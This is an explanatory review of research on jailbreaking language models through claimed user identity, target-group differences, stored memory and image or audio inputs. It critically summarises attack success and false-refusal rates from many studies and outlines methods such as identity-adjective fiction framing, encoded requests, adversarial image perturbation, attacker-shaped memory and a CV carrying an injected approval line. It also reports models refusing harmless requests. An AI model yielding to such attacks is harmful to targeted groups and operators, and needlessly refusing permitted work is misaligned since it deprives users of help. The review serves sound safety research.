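# How attackers exploit bias and non-text inputs in deployed AI systems

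## What are these attacks, and what do they attack?

Large language models are programs trained on vast collections of text to continue a piece of writing. Companies offer them as chatbots and build them into other software. Before release, developers train the models to refuse requests for harmful help. But whether a model refuses can depend on which people a request mentions, who the user claims to be, and whether the request arrives as text, image or sound, though none of these affects the harm. An attacker who finds such a difference can use it to get help the model would otherwise refuse.

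In a mild example from *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) asked GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which tools would cut down a stop sign. Both models refused. An attacker who still wants an answer can keep the purpose of the request and change either the people in it or the channel it arrives through, which leaves the answer just as harmful. To change the people, the attacker can add a line about who is asking or, where the request is for abuse, name a different victim. To change the channel, the attacker can put the same request in a picture or a recording.

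### Refusals and the ways around them

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It comes after the main training run, in which the model only learns to predict text. Developers use ratings from people or other models to reward useful answers to ordinary requests and refusals of dangerous ones. This can make the model refuse harmless requests too, which is called false refusal. A model that refused everything would be safe but useless, so developers have to balance false refusals against harmful answers.

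A jailbreak is an input a user makes to get a model to give output it was trained to refuse. In Wei and colleagues' more formal definition, the attacker starts from a request P that the model refuses, submits a modified version P′, and succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to P. They classed unclear outcomes separately, such as answers from a model that had failed to understand P′.

In a prompt injection attack, someone other than the user or operator hides instructions in material the model reads. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies jailbreaks as a kind of direct prompting attack and indirect prompt injection as a separate class. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C and published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, imagines a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a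 line in the CV telling the model to approve it. This can work because the model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one run of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. Nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between the two. The recruiter is the victim here, whereas in a jailbreak the person typing is the attacker. Images and sound can also carry hidden instructions.

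Many operators add an output filter to the model, a separate classifier that checks each answer before the user sees it. A jailbreak that works on the model alone may therefore fail against the full product.

### What the attacker can reach

Wei and colleagues assumed an attacker who has only a chat window. The attacker can send a request, read the reply and try again, but cannot see the model's training data or its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). Security researchers call this black-box access.

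An attacker who holds the weights has white-box access and can do much more. For a jailbreak through an altered image or recording, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the problem as an optimisation, which in simplified form is:

choose δ to maximise P(harmful output | X + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

X is the original input, δ is the change, and ε is a limit small enough that a person may not notice the change. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how each small change affects the probability of a harmful answer, then choose changes that increase it. Without the weights, the attacker has to estimate these effects through many queries, or build the attack on a model whose weights are public and hope that it also works on the target. The calculation suits images better than text because a pixel's value can be changed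 slightly, while a word can only be replaced with another word.

An attacker who has the weights can also run the model without its operator's filters, or retrain it until it stops refusing. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download. For a commercial service, an attacker using the chat window is the more realistic threat, unless someone steals or reconstructs the model. Jain and colleagues tabulated 65 works, of which 36 assumed black-box access, 16 white-box access, 4 something in between, and 9 a mixture.

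### How a model takes in an image

A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text. The common design has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, which are lists of numbers that describe its content. A connector, usually a small network, translates those vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then reads both. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) describes the joining step for several current models: the image vectors go into the same sequence as the text vectors before the language model processes either. In symbols,

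answer = g([T(text), C(E(image))])

where E is the image encoder, C the connector, T the step that turns words into vectors, and g the language model. There are other ways to make the join. In some models, for example, the language model consults the image through a separate attention mechanism. An audio-language model can follow the same plan with a sound encoder in place of E. A system that first transcribes speech and passes on the transcript is a different thing, because its language model only ever meets text.

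The order in which developers assemble the parts matters for safety. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes a popular recipe in which developers take a language model that has already had its main training, attach an image encoder through a small network (the connector), and train the combination, usually on questions about pictures. If the language model learned to refuse from typed requests, it learned to do so from the internal states those requests produce. The connector is trained to map images to whatever vectors help answer questions about pictures, which doesn't require a harmful request in a picture to produce the same state as that request in text. The picture may then produce a state that the language model can interpret well enough to answer but that doesn't trigger a refusal.

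Researchers describe this in terms of a refusal boundary. The model refuses a request when its internal state crosses that boundary. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMAligner*, found that in four open-weight models, far fewer unsafe requests crossed the boundary when they came with an image.

Adding an image can also make a model more likely to refuse. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank picture to requests and left the text unchanged. On harmless requests about sensitive subjects, three of the four commercially hosted models refused much more often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 12 refusals in 100 to 63. On harmful requests, the blank picture lowered attack success by 5 to 18 percentage points. Because a blank picture carries no part of the request, this experiment isolates the effect of having an attachment at all. It doesn't show what happens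 when the harmful content itself moves into the image.

### Three meanings of bias

Writers on AI use "bias" for at least three things, and an attacker exploits each of them differently.

The first is unequal refusal, in which a model refuses a request when it involves one group but grants it when it involves another. That group may be the user's claimed identity, meaning the group the user says or seems to belong to, or the target group, meaning the group the requested output would demean or harm. In a historical experiment on claimed identity, *BiasJailbreak* (Lee and Seong, 2024) wrapped harmful requests in a fiction-writing task and changed one adjective describing the writer. For target groups, *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models resisted the same kinds of jailbreak when the abuse was aimed at different people.

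These are easy to confuse. The caption to Lee and Seong's opening figure describes attacks "directed towards marginalized groups", although their prompts presented the writer as a member of the group. A reader who took the caption literally would conclude that the models protect those groups less from abuse, which the experiment did not test. The practical stakes also differ. Lying about oneself is easy, and the lie can accompany a request for almost any kind of harm. An attacker who wants to abuse a particular group can't simply switch to a less protected one, so uneven protection there mostly determines who gets hurt.

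A model can be less accurate for some groups than for others even if it refuses everyone's harmful requests at exactly the same rate. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) measures this on a task where a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. For each group, it calculates the share of high earners the model correctly identifies and the share of other people the model wrongly labels as high earners. The measure, equalized odds difference, is the larger of the gaps between groups in these two shares. Unequal accuracy causes harm when someone uses the model to sort applicants or claims.

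Bias can also mean a general lean in judgement unrelated to demographic groups. For example, a model biased toward authority rates an argument more highly when a professor's name is attached, so anyone can raise the rating by adding one. Judge models, which researchers use to decide whether another model's answer was harmful, can also be biased. Brito and colleagues were worried about self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour its own output, so they took a majority vote among three judge models instead of relying on one.

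### Counting successes

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate:

attack success rate = (harmful test requests for which the model gives the harmful output) ÷ (all harmful test requests)

Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful requests inside a jailbreak and the model gives the harmful output for 30 of them. The attack success rate is 30/200, or 15%. The defence rate, which Brito and colleagues report, is one minus that, or 85%. If the model also gives the harmful output for 6 of the same 200 requests without the jailbreak, the baseline is 3% and the jailbreak has added 12 percentage points.

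Baseline rates of unsafe responses can be large. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, the tested systems gave unsafe responses 11.08% of the time without a jailbreak and 18.65% of the time with one. The jailbreaks therefore added 7.57 percentage points, and attributing the full 18.65% to them would more than double their apparent effect.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on how many tries it gets. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) sent Claude Haiku 4.5 harmful requests in a coded visual form. The attack succeeded 15.1% of the time on a single try, and 40.9% when one success in five tries was enough. If every request had the same chance on every try, the second figure would be 1 − (1 − 0.151)⁵, or about 56%. The shortfall suggests that some requests are much harder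 to get through than others, and that repetition helps less with those. Two published rates may therefore measure different things, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons between such rates are unsound for similar reasons.

### Mismatched generalization

A change of group and a change of channel can both get past a refusal, and the idea that links them most directly is now a historical one. In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed that safety training fails in two ways, which they named competing objectives and mismatched generalization. With competing objectives, an attacker uses the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. Mismatched generalization occurs because the main training run covers a much wider range of material than safety training does, which leaves the model with abilities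 that safety training never touched. A request that calls on one of those abilities can get a competent answer and no refusal.

Wei and colleagues' clearest test used a standard machine encoding of text, which large models had learned from their training data. On 32 harmful requests in plain English, GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to 3% and Claude v1.3 to none. When the requests were encoded and the models were told to encode their replies, the rates rose to 34% and 38%. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed at 3%, but 91% of its outcomes were unclear, mostly because it could not follow the encoding. The larger models were vulnerable because they could follow it. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

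They had no access to the training data or weights of these models, and they called their confirmation indirect. The idea has remained a hypothesis since then. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it prominent but says that the reasons safeguards fail are still not sufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) returned to it to test whether techniques that a model resists individually can succeed in combination.

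Wei and colleagues tested only text, so applying their idea to images is an extension, though a natural one. A model that can read pictures but learned to refuse from typed requests is in much the same position as GPT-4 was with the encoding. This doesn't imply that images will always be easier to exploit than text. Azulay and colleagues also hid forbidden concepts in riddles, and the text riddles succeeded more often than the picture riddles on every model for which they report both (39.6% against 13.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5). Models misunderstood the picture riddles more often, which fits the 2023 account quite well, since an attack of this kind works only if the model understands the request.

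The link is looser for target groups. A request to demean disabled people uses ordinary language rather than an unusual format, but safety training may have included too few examples about that group. Brito and colleagues interpret their results this way, arguing that models learn "group-specific safeguards" when they should learn a general notion of harm. They infer this from how the models behave, without having seen the training data.

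Claimed identity fits worst. Lee and Seong suspect that safety training created the differences they measured by teaching models to treat some groups with special care, though they concede that the origin is hard to determine. If they are right, the training covered these cases but taught models the wrong behavior, which is nearly the opposite of a gap in coverage. Their fiction-writing frame also gives the model a harmless-looking task to help with, which looks more like competing objectives.

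## Do models refuse less depending on who the user claims to be?

Some models do, but which users they favour varies between experiments. In the best-known study, models gave more harmful answers to users who claimed to belong to marginalised groups. In other studies, models refused such users more often. The most consistent effects come from personal details that make a harmful request look innocent, which a group label seldom does on its own.

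### The BiasJailbreak study

The claim that attackers can benefit from posing as a member of a particular group comes from a study that Lee and Seong, of the security company Theori, first posted in October 2024. The models they tested are now outdated. They framed harmful requests from public test sets as fiction writing and varied only the adjective describing the writer. They got the adjectives by asking each model for words describing marginalised and privileged groups, which produced pairs such as "poor" and "wealthy".

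The table gives the attack success rates in per cent, with the gap in percentage points.

| Model | No adjective | Marginalised-group adjectives | Privileged-group adjectives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 22.0 | 24.2 | 18.5 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4 | 21.0 | 24.9 | 19.0 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 46.0 | 54.7 | 41.9 | 12.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.0 | 33.7 | 27.6 | 6.1 |
| Llama 2 | 24.0 | 28.1 | 19.3 | 8.8 |
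| Llama 3 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 19.0 | 21.8 | 16.8 | 5.0 |
| Qwen 2 | 17.0 | 19.7 | 16.7 | 3.0 |
| Phi-mini | 41.0 | 43.9 | 38.3 | 5.6 |

The best evidence in the study is that the gap is in the same direction for all nine models. Its size is less stable. Llama 2's gap shrank from 8.8 points to 2.8 on a second set of harmful requests.

In their abstract, Lee and Seong report a larger gap of 20 points for GPT-4o, but that figure compares only one pair of terms, "non-binary" and "cisgender". The average over the terms they tested was 12.8 points. GPT-4o had listed more than 40 pairs, and the widest gap among so many will usually overstate the typical one.

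Even that average compares one false claim with another. An attacker would want to know how much a false claim adds over making none. For GPT-4o it adds 8.7 points, raising the rate from 46.0% with the fiction frame and no adjective to 54.7%. Lee and Seong give no rate for the same requests outside the frame, so it's unclear how many GPT-4o would have answered anyway.

They also added the adjectives to an existing, much stronger jailbreak. Its success rate rose from 98% to 100% on Llama 2 and from 95% to 99% on Phi-mini. With 100 test cases per model, those gains amount to two and four extra successes, and the rates were already so high that they could barely rise further.

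### Problems with the inference

Lee and Seong describe success in two ways. In one passage, they count an answer as a success if it lacks a stock refusal phrase, such as an apology. In another, the answer has to contain the harmful content. The difference matters for fiction because a model can write a tame story about a dangerous subject without apologising or telling the attacker anything useful. If the published rates follow the looser definition, harmless stories may account for part of the gap.

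The choice of adjectives is also a problem. GPT-4o's list of marginalised groups included "incarcerated", "homeless" and "substance dependent". A writer who has been to prison has an obvious reason to write about crime, so a model might comply more often because the request is plausible, which has little to do with protecting a group. Some pairs, such as "artisanal" and "mass-produced", hardly describe people.

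As a control, Lee and Seong tested eight ordinary adjectives. They appear to have used Llama 2, since the 24% baseline matches that model. "Slow" raised the success rate by 7 points, as much as "poor" and more than "female" (4 points) or "black" (2.3 points). But they ran each test only three times, and the 95% confidence interval for "slow" runs from a fall of 7.6 points to a rise of 21.6, so the rise may be noise.

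The results for the group terms are similar. The interval includes zero for seven of the nine marginalised-group adjectives. "LGBTQ" made no difference on average, and "rich", a privileged-group term, raised success by 2.7 points. "Big" and "cold" lowered it by 4 and 3 points, with intervals that exclude zero, so adjectives that don't name a group can evidently also shift the result by a few points.

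The averages still lean in the direction Lee and Seong claim. They rise 4.3 points for marginalised-group terms and fall 2.9 points for privileged-group terms and 0.5 for the ordinary adjectives. The words "white", "heterosexual" and "straight" account for all of the privileged-group fall. This looks like a real but uneven sensitivity to some identity words.

The researchers suspect that safety training created the gap, but they have weaker evidence for this than for the gap itself. They did not compare the same model before and after the training, which would have been necessary to isolate that cause. They acknowledge that the main training data or an operator's standing instructions could also be responsible.

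### An earlier experiment with the opposite result

Li, Chen and Saphra tested GPT-3.5 without framing the requests as fiction in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), a few months before BiasJailbreak appeared. This work is also dated. They opened each conversation with a short ChatGPT-written biography of the user, then made a sensitive request. They sent more than 225,000 requests.

When asked for dangerous or illegal information, GPT-3.5 refused women more often than men and Asian-American users more often than users of other ethnicities. It was most lenient with the oldest users. The results for women and Asian-Americans are evidence against the idea that models are more lenient with marginalised groups in general. Lee and Seong also tested GPT-3.5, so a difference between models is unlikely to explain the conflict with their results. The fiction frame or the choice of requests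 might explain it.

Political requests produced much larger differences. GPT-3.5 refused to argue for conservative positions 44% of the time for conservative users and 76% of the time for liberal users. It refused to argue for liberal positions 68% of the time for conservative users and 40% of the time for liberal users. The model also seems to have inferred politics from less direct clues. It treated fans of American football teams with conservative followings more like declared conservatives, with a correlation of 0.42. But stated politics had no significant effect on how often it refused requests for dangerous information, which matter most for a jailbreak.

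These results call for caution. Li and colleagues kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for some biographies and granted for others, which makes identity look more influential than it would be across all harmful requests. The wording of the biographies also mattered, since refusal rates on requests for dangerous information differed significantly between sets of biographies for the same ethnic group.

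### False refusals of harmless tasks

In September 2025, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues published a much broader experiment on how personas affect refusals, *No for Some, Yes for Others*. They tested 16 open-weight models from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families, with 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability. The models had three harmless tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating how polite a text is, and rating how offensive it is. The researchers used nine paraphrases of each task to account for the effect of wording. The full set of combinations was too large to run, so they drew a balanced random sample of 30,000 to 50,000 prompts per task.

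False refusals averaged 1.4% on the logic task, 5.6% on politeness and 14.7% on offensiveness. The choice of model explained most of the variation, followed by the task, the persona and the paraphrase. On the offensiveness task, the rate fell from 87.4% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 0.1% for a small Llama 3.2 model. It also fell from 17.3% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 to zero for Qwen 2.5 at the same size. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that personas matter less as models become more capable and that earlier work probably overestimated their effect.

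Gemma is an exception. The first-generation 7-billion-parameter model falsely refused 0.2% of offensiveness prompts, and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 refused 13.2%. Nearly all of Gemma 2's refusals disappeared when the prompt contained no persona.

Averaged over models and the two sensitive tasks, false refusals were highest for the Black persona (14.7%), followed by the white one (12.3%), and lowest for "able-bodied" (4.2%) and "man" (4.3%). This pattern doesn't match a simple division into marginalised and privileged groups either. Some models may react to any mention of race.

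These results do not directly test BiasJailbreak, because the prompts asked how a person from a given group would label a text. The model had to adopt that person's viewpoint, and the user claimed no identity. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) instead uses a first-person statement, which earlier research had found makes models attribute the identity to the user rather than to themselves.

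The requests were also harmless. If a model no longer refuses harmless tasks, its refusal rate on them is zero for every persona. It may still refuse most harmful requests, and the user's claimed identity could affect those refusals. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues do show that the choice of model or task can easily outweigh a persona effect, which is a good reason not to generalise from one fictional framing.

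### Disinformation for a chosen reader

An attacker can also tell the model who the text is for. In *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards, Personalisation, and Disinformation*, Leite, Arora and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to write articles promoting 324 false stories. They compared the plain request with a version that told the model to adapt the article to one of 150 audiences, each a combination of country, generation and political orientation. The experiment produced about 1.6 million texts in English, Russian, Portuguese and Hindi.

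A response counted as a jailbreak if it was a fluent article with no warning attached. The overall jailbreak rate rose from 78.2% for the plain requests to 82.2% for the personalised ones. Gemma 2 had the largest increase, from 53.5% to 63.6%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose only from 52.4% to 53.3%. The abstract describes a significant increase for every model, but Llama 3's rate fell from 76.1% to 74.7%. The increase was nearly 8 percentage points in English and 0.1 in Hindi.

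*Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (2024), a smaller study in English using six false stories, had already found that asking for personalisation triggered fewer safety filters. Both studies found an effect in the same direction, but neither tested the effect of who the user claims to be, because the demographic details describe the person the article is meant to persuade.

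In the experiment by Leite and colleagues, the personalised request also told the model to be specific and to use cultural references. Those instructions, rather than the demographic details, might have lowered refusals by turning the request into a writing exercise. Testing the same instructions without a named audience would have separated the two effects. In practice, the high starting rate matters more, because these models, all from 2024 or earlier, wrote most of the disinformation even without a persona.

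### Tests from 2026

The 2026 result closest to Lee and Seong's comes from *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, which tests five models on joke requests covering 33 identities. Each request names a speaker and the people the joke is about, and swapping the two shows whether a model treats both directions alike. All five models refused less when a Black speaker joked about white people than when a white speaker joked about Black people. The asymmetry was 16.3% on Claude 3.5 Haiku, 25.0% on Grok 4, 33.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 43.8% on both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner.

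These effects are large and favour the marginalised speaker, but they come from the most lopsided pair within race, the category chosen here. For Jewish and atheist speakers, the asymmetry ranged from 3.8% on Grok 4 to 31.3% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The swap changes the target group as well as the speaker, so the result mixes trust in the speaker with protection of the target. Many people would also judge the two jokes differently. A preference about jokes may not carry over to requests for a weapon or a fraud, where the harm is the same whoever asks.

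On ordinary requests, stating a marginalised identity can instead make a model refuse more often. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two open-weight models to finish about 2,200 Wikipedia sentences on gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions, the user said he was a Black, white or Singaporean man. In others, the instruction used features of African American Vernacular English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Qwen 3 never refused, but Gemma 3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was white.

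Refusals fell sharply when the instruction was in dialect, which Haq and Saldías call a "dialect jailbreak", but their counts don't really support the name. Of the 1,743 responses they classed as refusals, only 38 were outright refusals on policy grounds. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt. There were 630 evasions for the stated Black identity, 116 for African American Vernacular English, 95 for standard English with no stated identity, and 16 for Singlish. An attacker would therefore have gained nothing by switching from standard English to African American Vernacular English, though Singlish did produce fewer evasions.

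The white and Singaporean biographies together produced another 848 evasions. Adding any biography seems to have made Gemma 3 less likely to complete the sentence, and the dialect versions avoided this mainly by leaving the biography out. The sentences were harmless in any case, and Haq and Saldías leave open whether dialect would help with malicious requests. They wrote the dialect phrases with help from a language model and checked them against linguistic guides, so native speakers' own writing might give different results. (Speech adds accent, which no text experiment can test.)

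Two studies from November 2026 look at users in distress. One of them, *Safer for Whom?*, pairs questions from an eating-disorder forum with biographies that vary in vulnerability, body mass index, gender and race. It describes the existing evidence as mixed on whether models reliably pick up subtle signs of identity.

*CompAIssionate Other* (2026) measures refusals on 654 posts about suicidal thoughts. It includes ordinary disclosures, which help show how much any personal detail can change a model's refusal rate. Under one set of instructions, saying that the user was a student raised refusals by Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini from 15.9% to 17.7%. Under another, it lowered them from 7.8% to 4.4%. Refusals by Gemini 3.8 Flash, the newest model in any of these experiments, rose only from 1.2% to 1.4% under the first set. Differences of two or three points between identity groups are therefore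 weak evidence of bias unless the experiment includes neutral disclosures like this one.

### What the system remembers about the user

Many chatbots now store facts from earlier conversations and retrieve them when they seem relevant, so a user's background can affect an answer even if the current request doesn't mention it. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, tested this with invented users whose harmless chat histories covered hobbies, work, routines and plans. The researchers sent each model the same harmful requests with no memory and then with each of five memory systems, which supplied three memories at a time.

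Attack success rose for every model with every memory system. On GPT-4o, it rose from 14.5% to between 24.5% and 29.3%, depending on the memory system. On DeepSeek-V3.2, it rose from 9.0% to between 21.4% and 30.9%. It rose least on GPT-4o-mini, from 23.1% to between 26.8% and 29.7%.

Guo and colleagues explain this as "intent legitimation," in which the model uses a true but irrelevant fact to infer a harmless purpose. In their example, a system that remembers a user's hiking trips mistakes a harmful request for a question about campfires. To test this, they added conversations on a single theme, such as money trouble or loneliness, to the histories. On GPT-4o, attack success rose mainly for harmful requests related to that theme. For unrelated requests it stayed level or fell, so the extra text alone can't explain the increase.

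This mechanism may also explain part of the BiasJailbreak result. Claiming to be an incarcerated writer gives a crime story a plausible purpose, much as mentioning a hiking trip does for a question about fire. It would be a weaker explanation for the effect of "Native American", which raised success by 9 points in Lee and Seong's test but has no obvious connection to most of the requests.

The users in that experiment had not tried to deceive anyone, but an attacker can deliberately build up a suitable history through ordinary conversation and make the harmful request later. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports an average attack success rate of 3.9% without memory and between about 18.2% and 24.6% with memory shaped by the attacker. The final request needs no jailbreak wording, so a filter that reads only the latest message would miss the preparation.

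Neither memory experiment isolates the effect of group identity. Haq and Saldías worry about systems that store it too, because they put users' stated identities in the system prompt, the standing instructions where some products also keep remembered facts. If Gemma 3's behaviour is typical, a user who once mentioned being Black could keep getting extra refusals in later conversations without knowing why.

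## Are some groups less protected from abusive output than others?

Most tested models resist requests to abuse some groups more reliably than requests to abuse others. In the largest jailbreak test, models protected people with disabilities least. In tests that used plain requests instead of jailbreaks, models often protected majority groups least. The gaps can be large, but few tests use the same wording for every group, so differences in wording may explain some of them.

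The ideal experiment keeps the attack the same, changes only the target group and compares defence rates, the share of attacks the model resists. If a model resists 60 of 100 attacks on one group and 30 of 100 on another, the gap is 30 percentage points. The comparison is fair only if the two sets of attacks are equally easy to recognise and request equally harmful output.

### The MiJaBench test

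In January 2026, Brito and colleagues released MiJaBench, a set of 43,961 jailbreak prompts in English and Portuguese aimed at 16 minority groups. Each prompt combines a hateful statement from an existing collection, an unrelated setting such as a sporting contest, and one of four jailbreak strategies. Qwen-3-235B, a large open-weight model, wrote each combination as a single request. Each group has about 2,000 prompts per language. The researchers sent every prompt to 14 models: four sizes each of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, plus Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini.

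Within a single model, the defence rate differed by up to 42 percentage points between groups. The table shows how many percentage points each group's rate was from the average, for groups that appear in both languages.

| Target group | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.29 | +4.91 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.50 | +3.10 |
| Muslims | +4.89 | +2.11 |
| Jews | +1.24 | +4.38 |
| Native peoples | −2.10 | −1.13 |
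| Women | −3.35 | +0.53 |
| People with disabilities | −8.05 | −4.07 |

The order is similar in both languages, but the gaps are much smaller in Portuguese. Brito and colleagues suspect that models learned these distinctions mainly from English material. The Portuguese statements also came from a different collection, which alone could have narrowed the gaps.

The jailbreak strategy mattered about as much as the targeted group. Models resisted about 39% of attacks that disguised the request in another language or format, but only 7% of those that presented a hateful claim as a premise to reason from. The setting made almost no difference.

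### Checking the judges

Three bilingual experts labelled 2,112 responses to check the three judge models. The sample had one apparent success and one apparent refusal for each combination of language, group, strategy and model. That total fits 12 models rather than 14, so the experts probably saw no responses from the two commercial models.

The majority vote of the three judges matched the human labels 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. One judge, Qwen-3-235B, did just as well on its own. However, it had also generated the attacks, and smaller Qwen models were among those tested.

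Brito and colleagues report this accuracy by language, not by target group. If the judges miss abuse of some groups more often, their errors will look like differences in protection. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) gives some idea of the risk. It had four recent Chinese models classify hateful sentences in which only the name of the group changed. Changing the name reversed the verdict for 10.5% of the sentence templates on Hy4, 6.2% on DeepSeek, 2.2% on GLM and 0.9% on MiniMax. MiJaBench used other judges, but errors of this size are unlikely to explain a gap of 42 points, although they could explain a gap of a few points.

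### Do larger models protect people less equally?

Brito and colleagues measure inequality by the standard deviation of the groups' defence rates, which is roughly how far a typical group lies from the average. A model that resisted no attacks would have a standard deviation of zero. The Qwen-3 model with 1.7 billion parameters came close, with an average defence rate of 2% and a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. The groups' rates were almost equal because nearly every attack worked, whichever group it targeted.

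The 32-billion-parameter version resisted an average of 16% of attacks, with a spread of 6.2 percentage points. It resisted 31% of attacks on Black people, but only 7% on people with mental disabilities and 8% on people with physical disabilities.

Some of the wider spread is expected, because rates that are all close to zero can't differ much. But the spread also grew relative to the average, from about a fifth of it to nearly two-fifths, so the larger model's extra resistance was uneven across groups.

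Brito and colleagues write that the rates for disabled people "stagnate", which is too strong. The small model's rates averaged 2% across 13 groups, with a spread of 0.4 points, so no group's rate can have been much above 4%. The larger model therefore protected disabled people better than the small one did, although the improvement was far smaller than for Black people.

The smallest Llama model, Llama-3.2-1B, complicates the claim about size. It has only about a billion parameters but resisted 36% of attacks, more than Qwen-3-32B (16%), Gemma-3-27B (24%) or GPT-4o mini (28%). Its spread was 0.059, slightly below that of Qwen-3-32B. Within each of the three open-weight families, larger models still tended to have wider spreads. But training evidently matters a great deal, and Brito and colleagues improved this Llama model further by retraining it on their data.

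MiJaBench contains no harmless prompts, so it's hard to tell how good the Llama result is. Llama-3.2-1B may detect abuse unusually well, or it may just refuse more prompts of every kind. The same doubt applies to the well-protected groups, since a model can refuse a prompt because it names a group, regardless of the request.

There is good evidence that some models refuse harmless requests that mention social groups. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models on harmful and harmless prompts. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of the harmless prompts about Jews and 11.52% of those about Latinos. In one case, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud of their Jewish heritage. Models sometimes also refuse to help remove hate from a text. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), Mixtral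 refused this task for 3.7% of texts in one collection and 32.5% in another that names social groups much more often. The collections may differ in other ways, but this is the pattern we would expect if group names trigger refusals.

### Same recipe, different wording

The attacks on different groups share only a method, although Brito and colleagues describe them as identical. Each group has its own hateful statements, and the rewriting model turned each statement into a new request.

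In the pair of examples chosen to illustrate unequal protection, Llama 3.3 70B refused an attack on Mexicans and complied with one on Chinese people, although both used the same strategy and the same type of setting. The prompt about Mexicans asked for a policy restricting where immigrants could settle, partly on genetic grounds, while the prompt about Chinese people asked for a handicap in an imaginary relay race. Both requests are racist, but a model might refuse the settlement policy because it is more serious, rather than because of the group it targets.

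Brito and colleagues resampled their prompts and found that each group's result was typically uncertain by about 2 points, so the larger gaps between groups are unlikely to be due to chance. But resampling doesn't correct the comparison if the statements about one group are consistently milder or subtler than those about another.

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) used a cleaner design in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*. They prepared 800 requests for demeaning text, each with a blank for the target, and filled each blank with 41 groups in turn. They sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024.

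Refusal rates varied by group even when the prompts were worded the same way. Among religious groups, all three models refused abuse of Jews and Muslims most often and abuse of Taoists least often. Mexicans were among the three most protected nationalities on every model, while Americans, Canadians and French people were among the least protected. Gemini and Llama refused abuse of transgender people more often than abuse of men or women, but GPT-4o's refusal rates did not differ significantly by gender.

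Khorramrouz and Levy's study is better evidence than MiJaBench that the name of the group changes the model's decision. It also includes majority groups, which MiJaBench leaves out. But it did not measure how severe the harm would be for each group. A stereotype about French people may do less damage than one about Jews, and a model that took this into account would also produce unequal rates.

### Is disability really the weak spot?

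Khorramrouz and Levy did not test disability, so their study cannot confirm MiJaBench's most striking result. Al Hasan and Biswas tested disability without jailbreaks and conclude that models protect disabled people much less than racial and religious groups.

In their figures, though, the group with the highest rate of harmful answers varies by model. The highest rate for any group was 8.99%, for prompts about mental disability on Airavata, a small Indian model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the highest reported rate was for prompts about women (0.20%), and on DeepSeek-R1-7B it was for prompts about Jews (0.59%). The rates also depend heavily on which model judges the answers. Llama-3.1-8B's overall rate was 0.11% with one judge model and 1.12% with another, a larger difference than any reported gap between groups for that model.

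The agreement with MiJaBench is also weaker support than it looks, because both studies took their English material on disability from ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of hateful statements published in 2022. If ToxiGen's statements about disability are unusually hard to recognise as hateful, both studies would find weak protection for disabled people.

In the joke experiment in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, by contrast, four of the five models had refusal rates 47.5 to 63.8 percentage points higher when an able-bodied speaker joked about a physically disabled person than when the roles were reversed. Those models seem quite protective of disabled people when a request openly makes them the butt of a joke. Their protection may fail mainly when a jailbreak or an indirect statement hides the abuse, but nobody seems to have tested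 this with matched wording.

### Using one group to reach another

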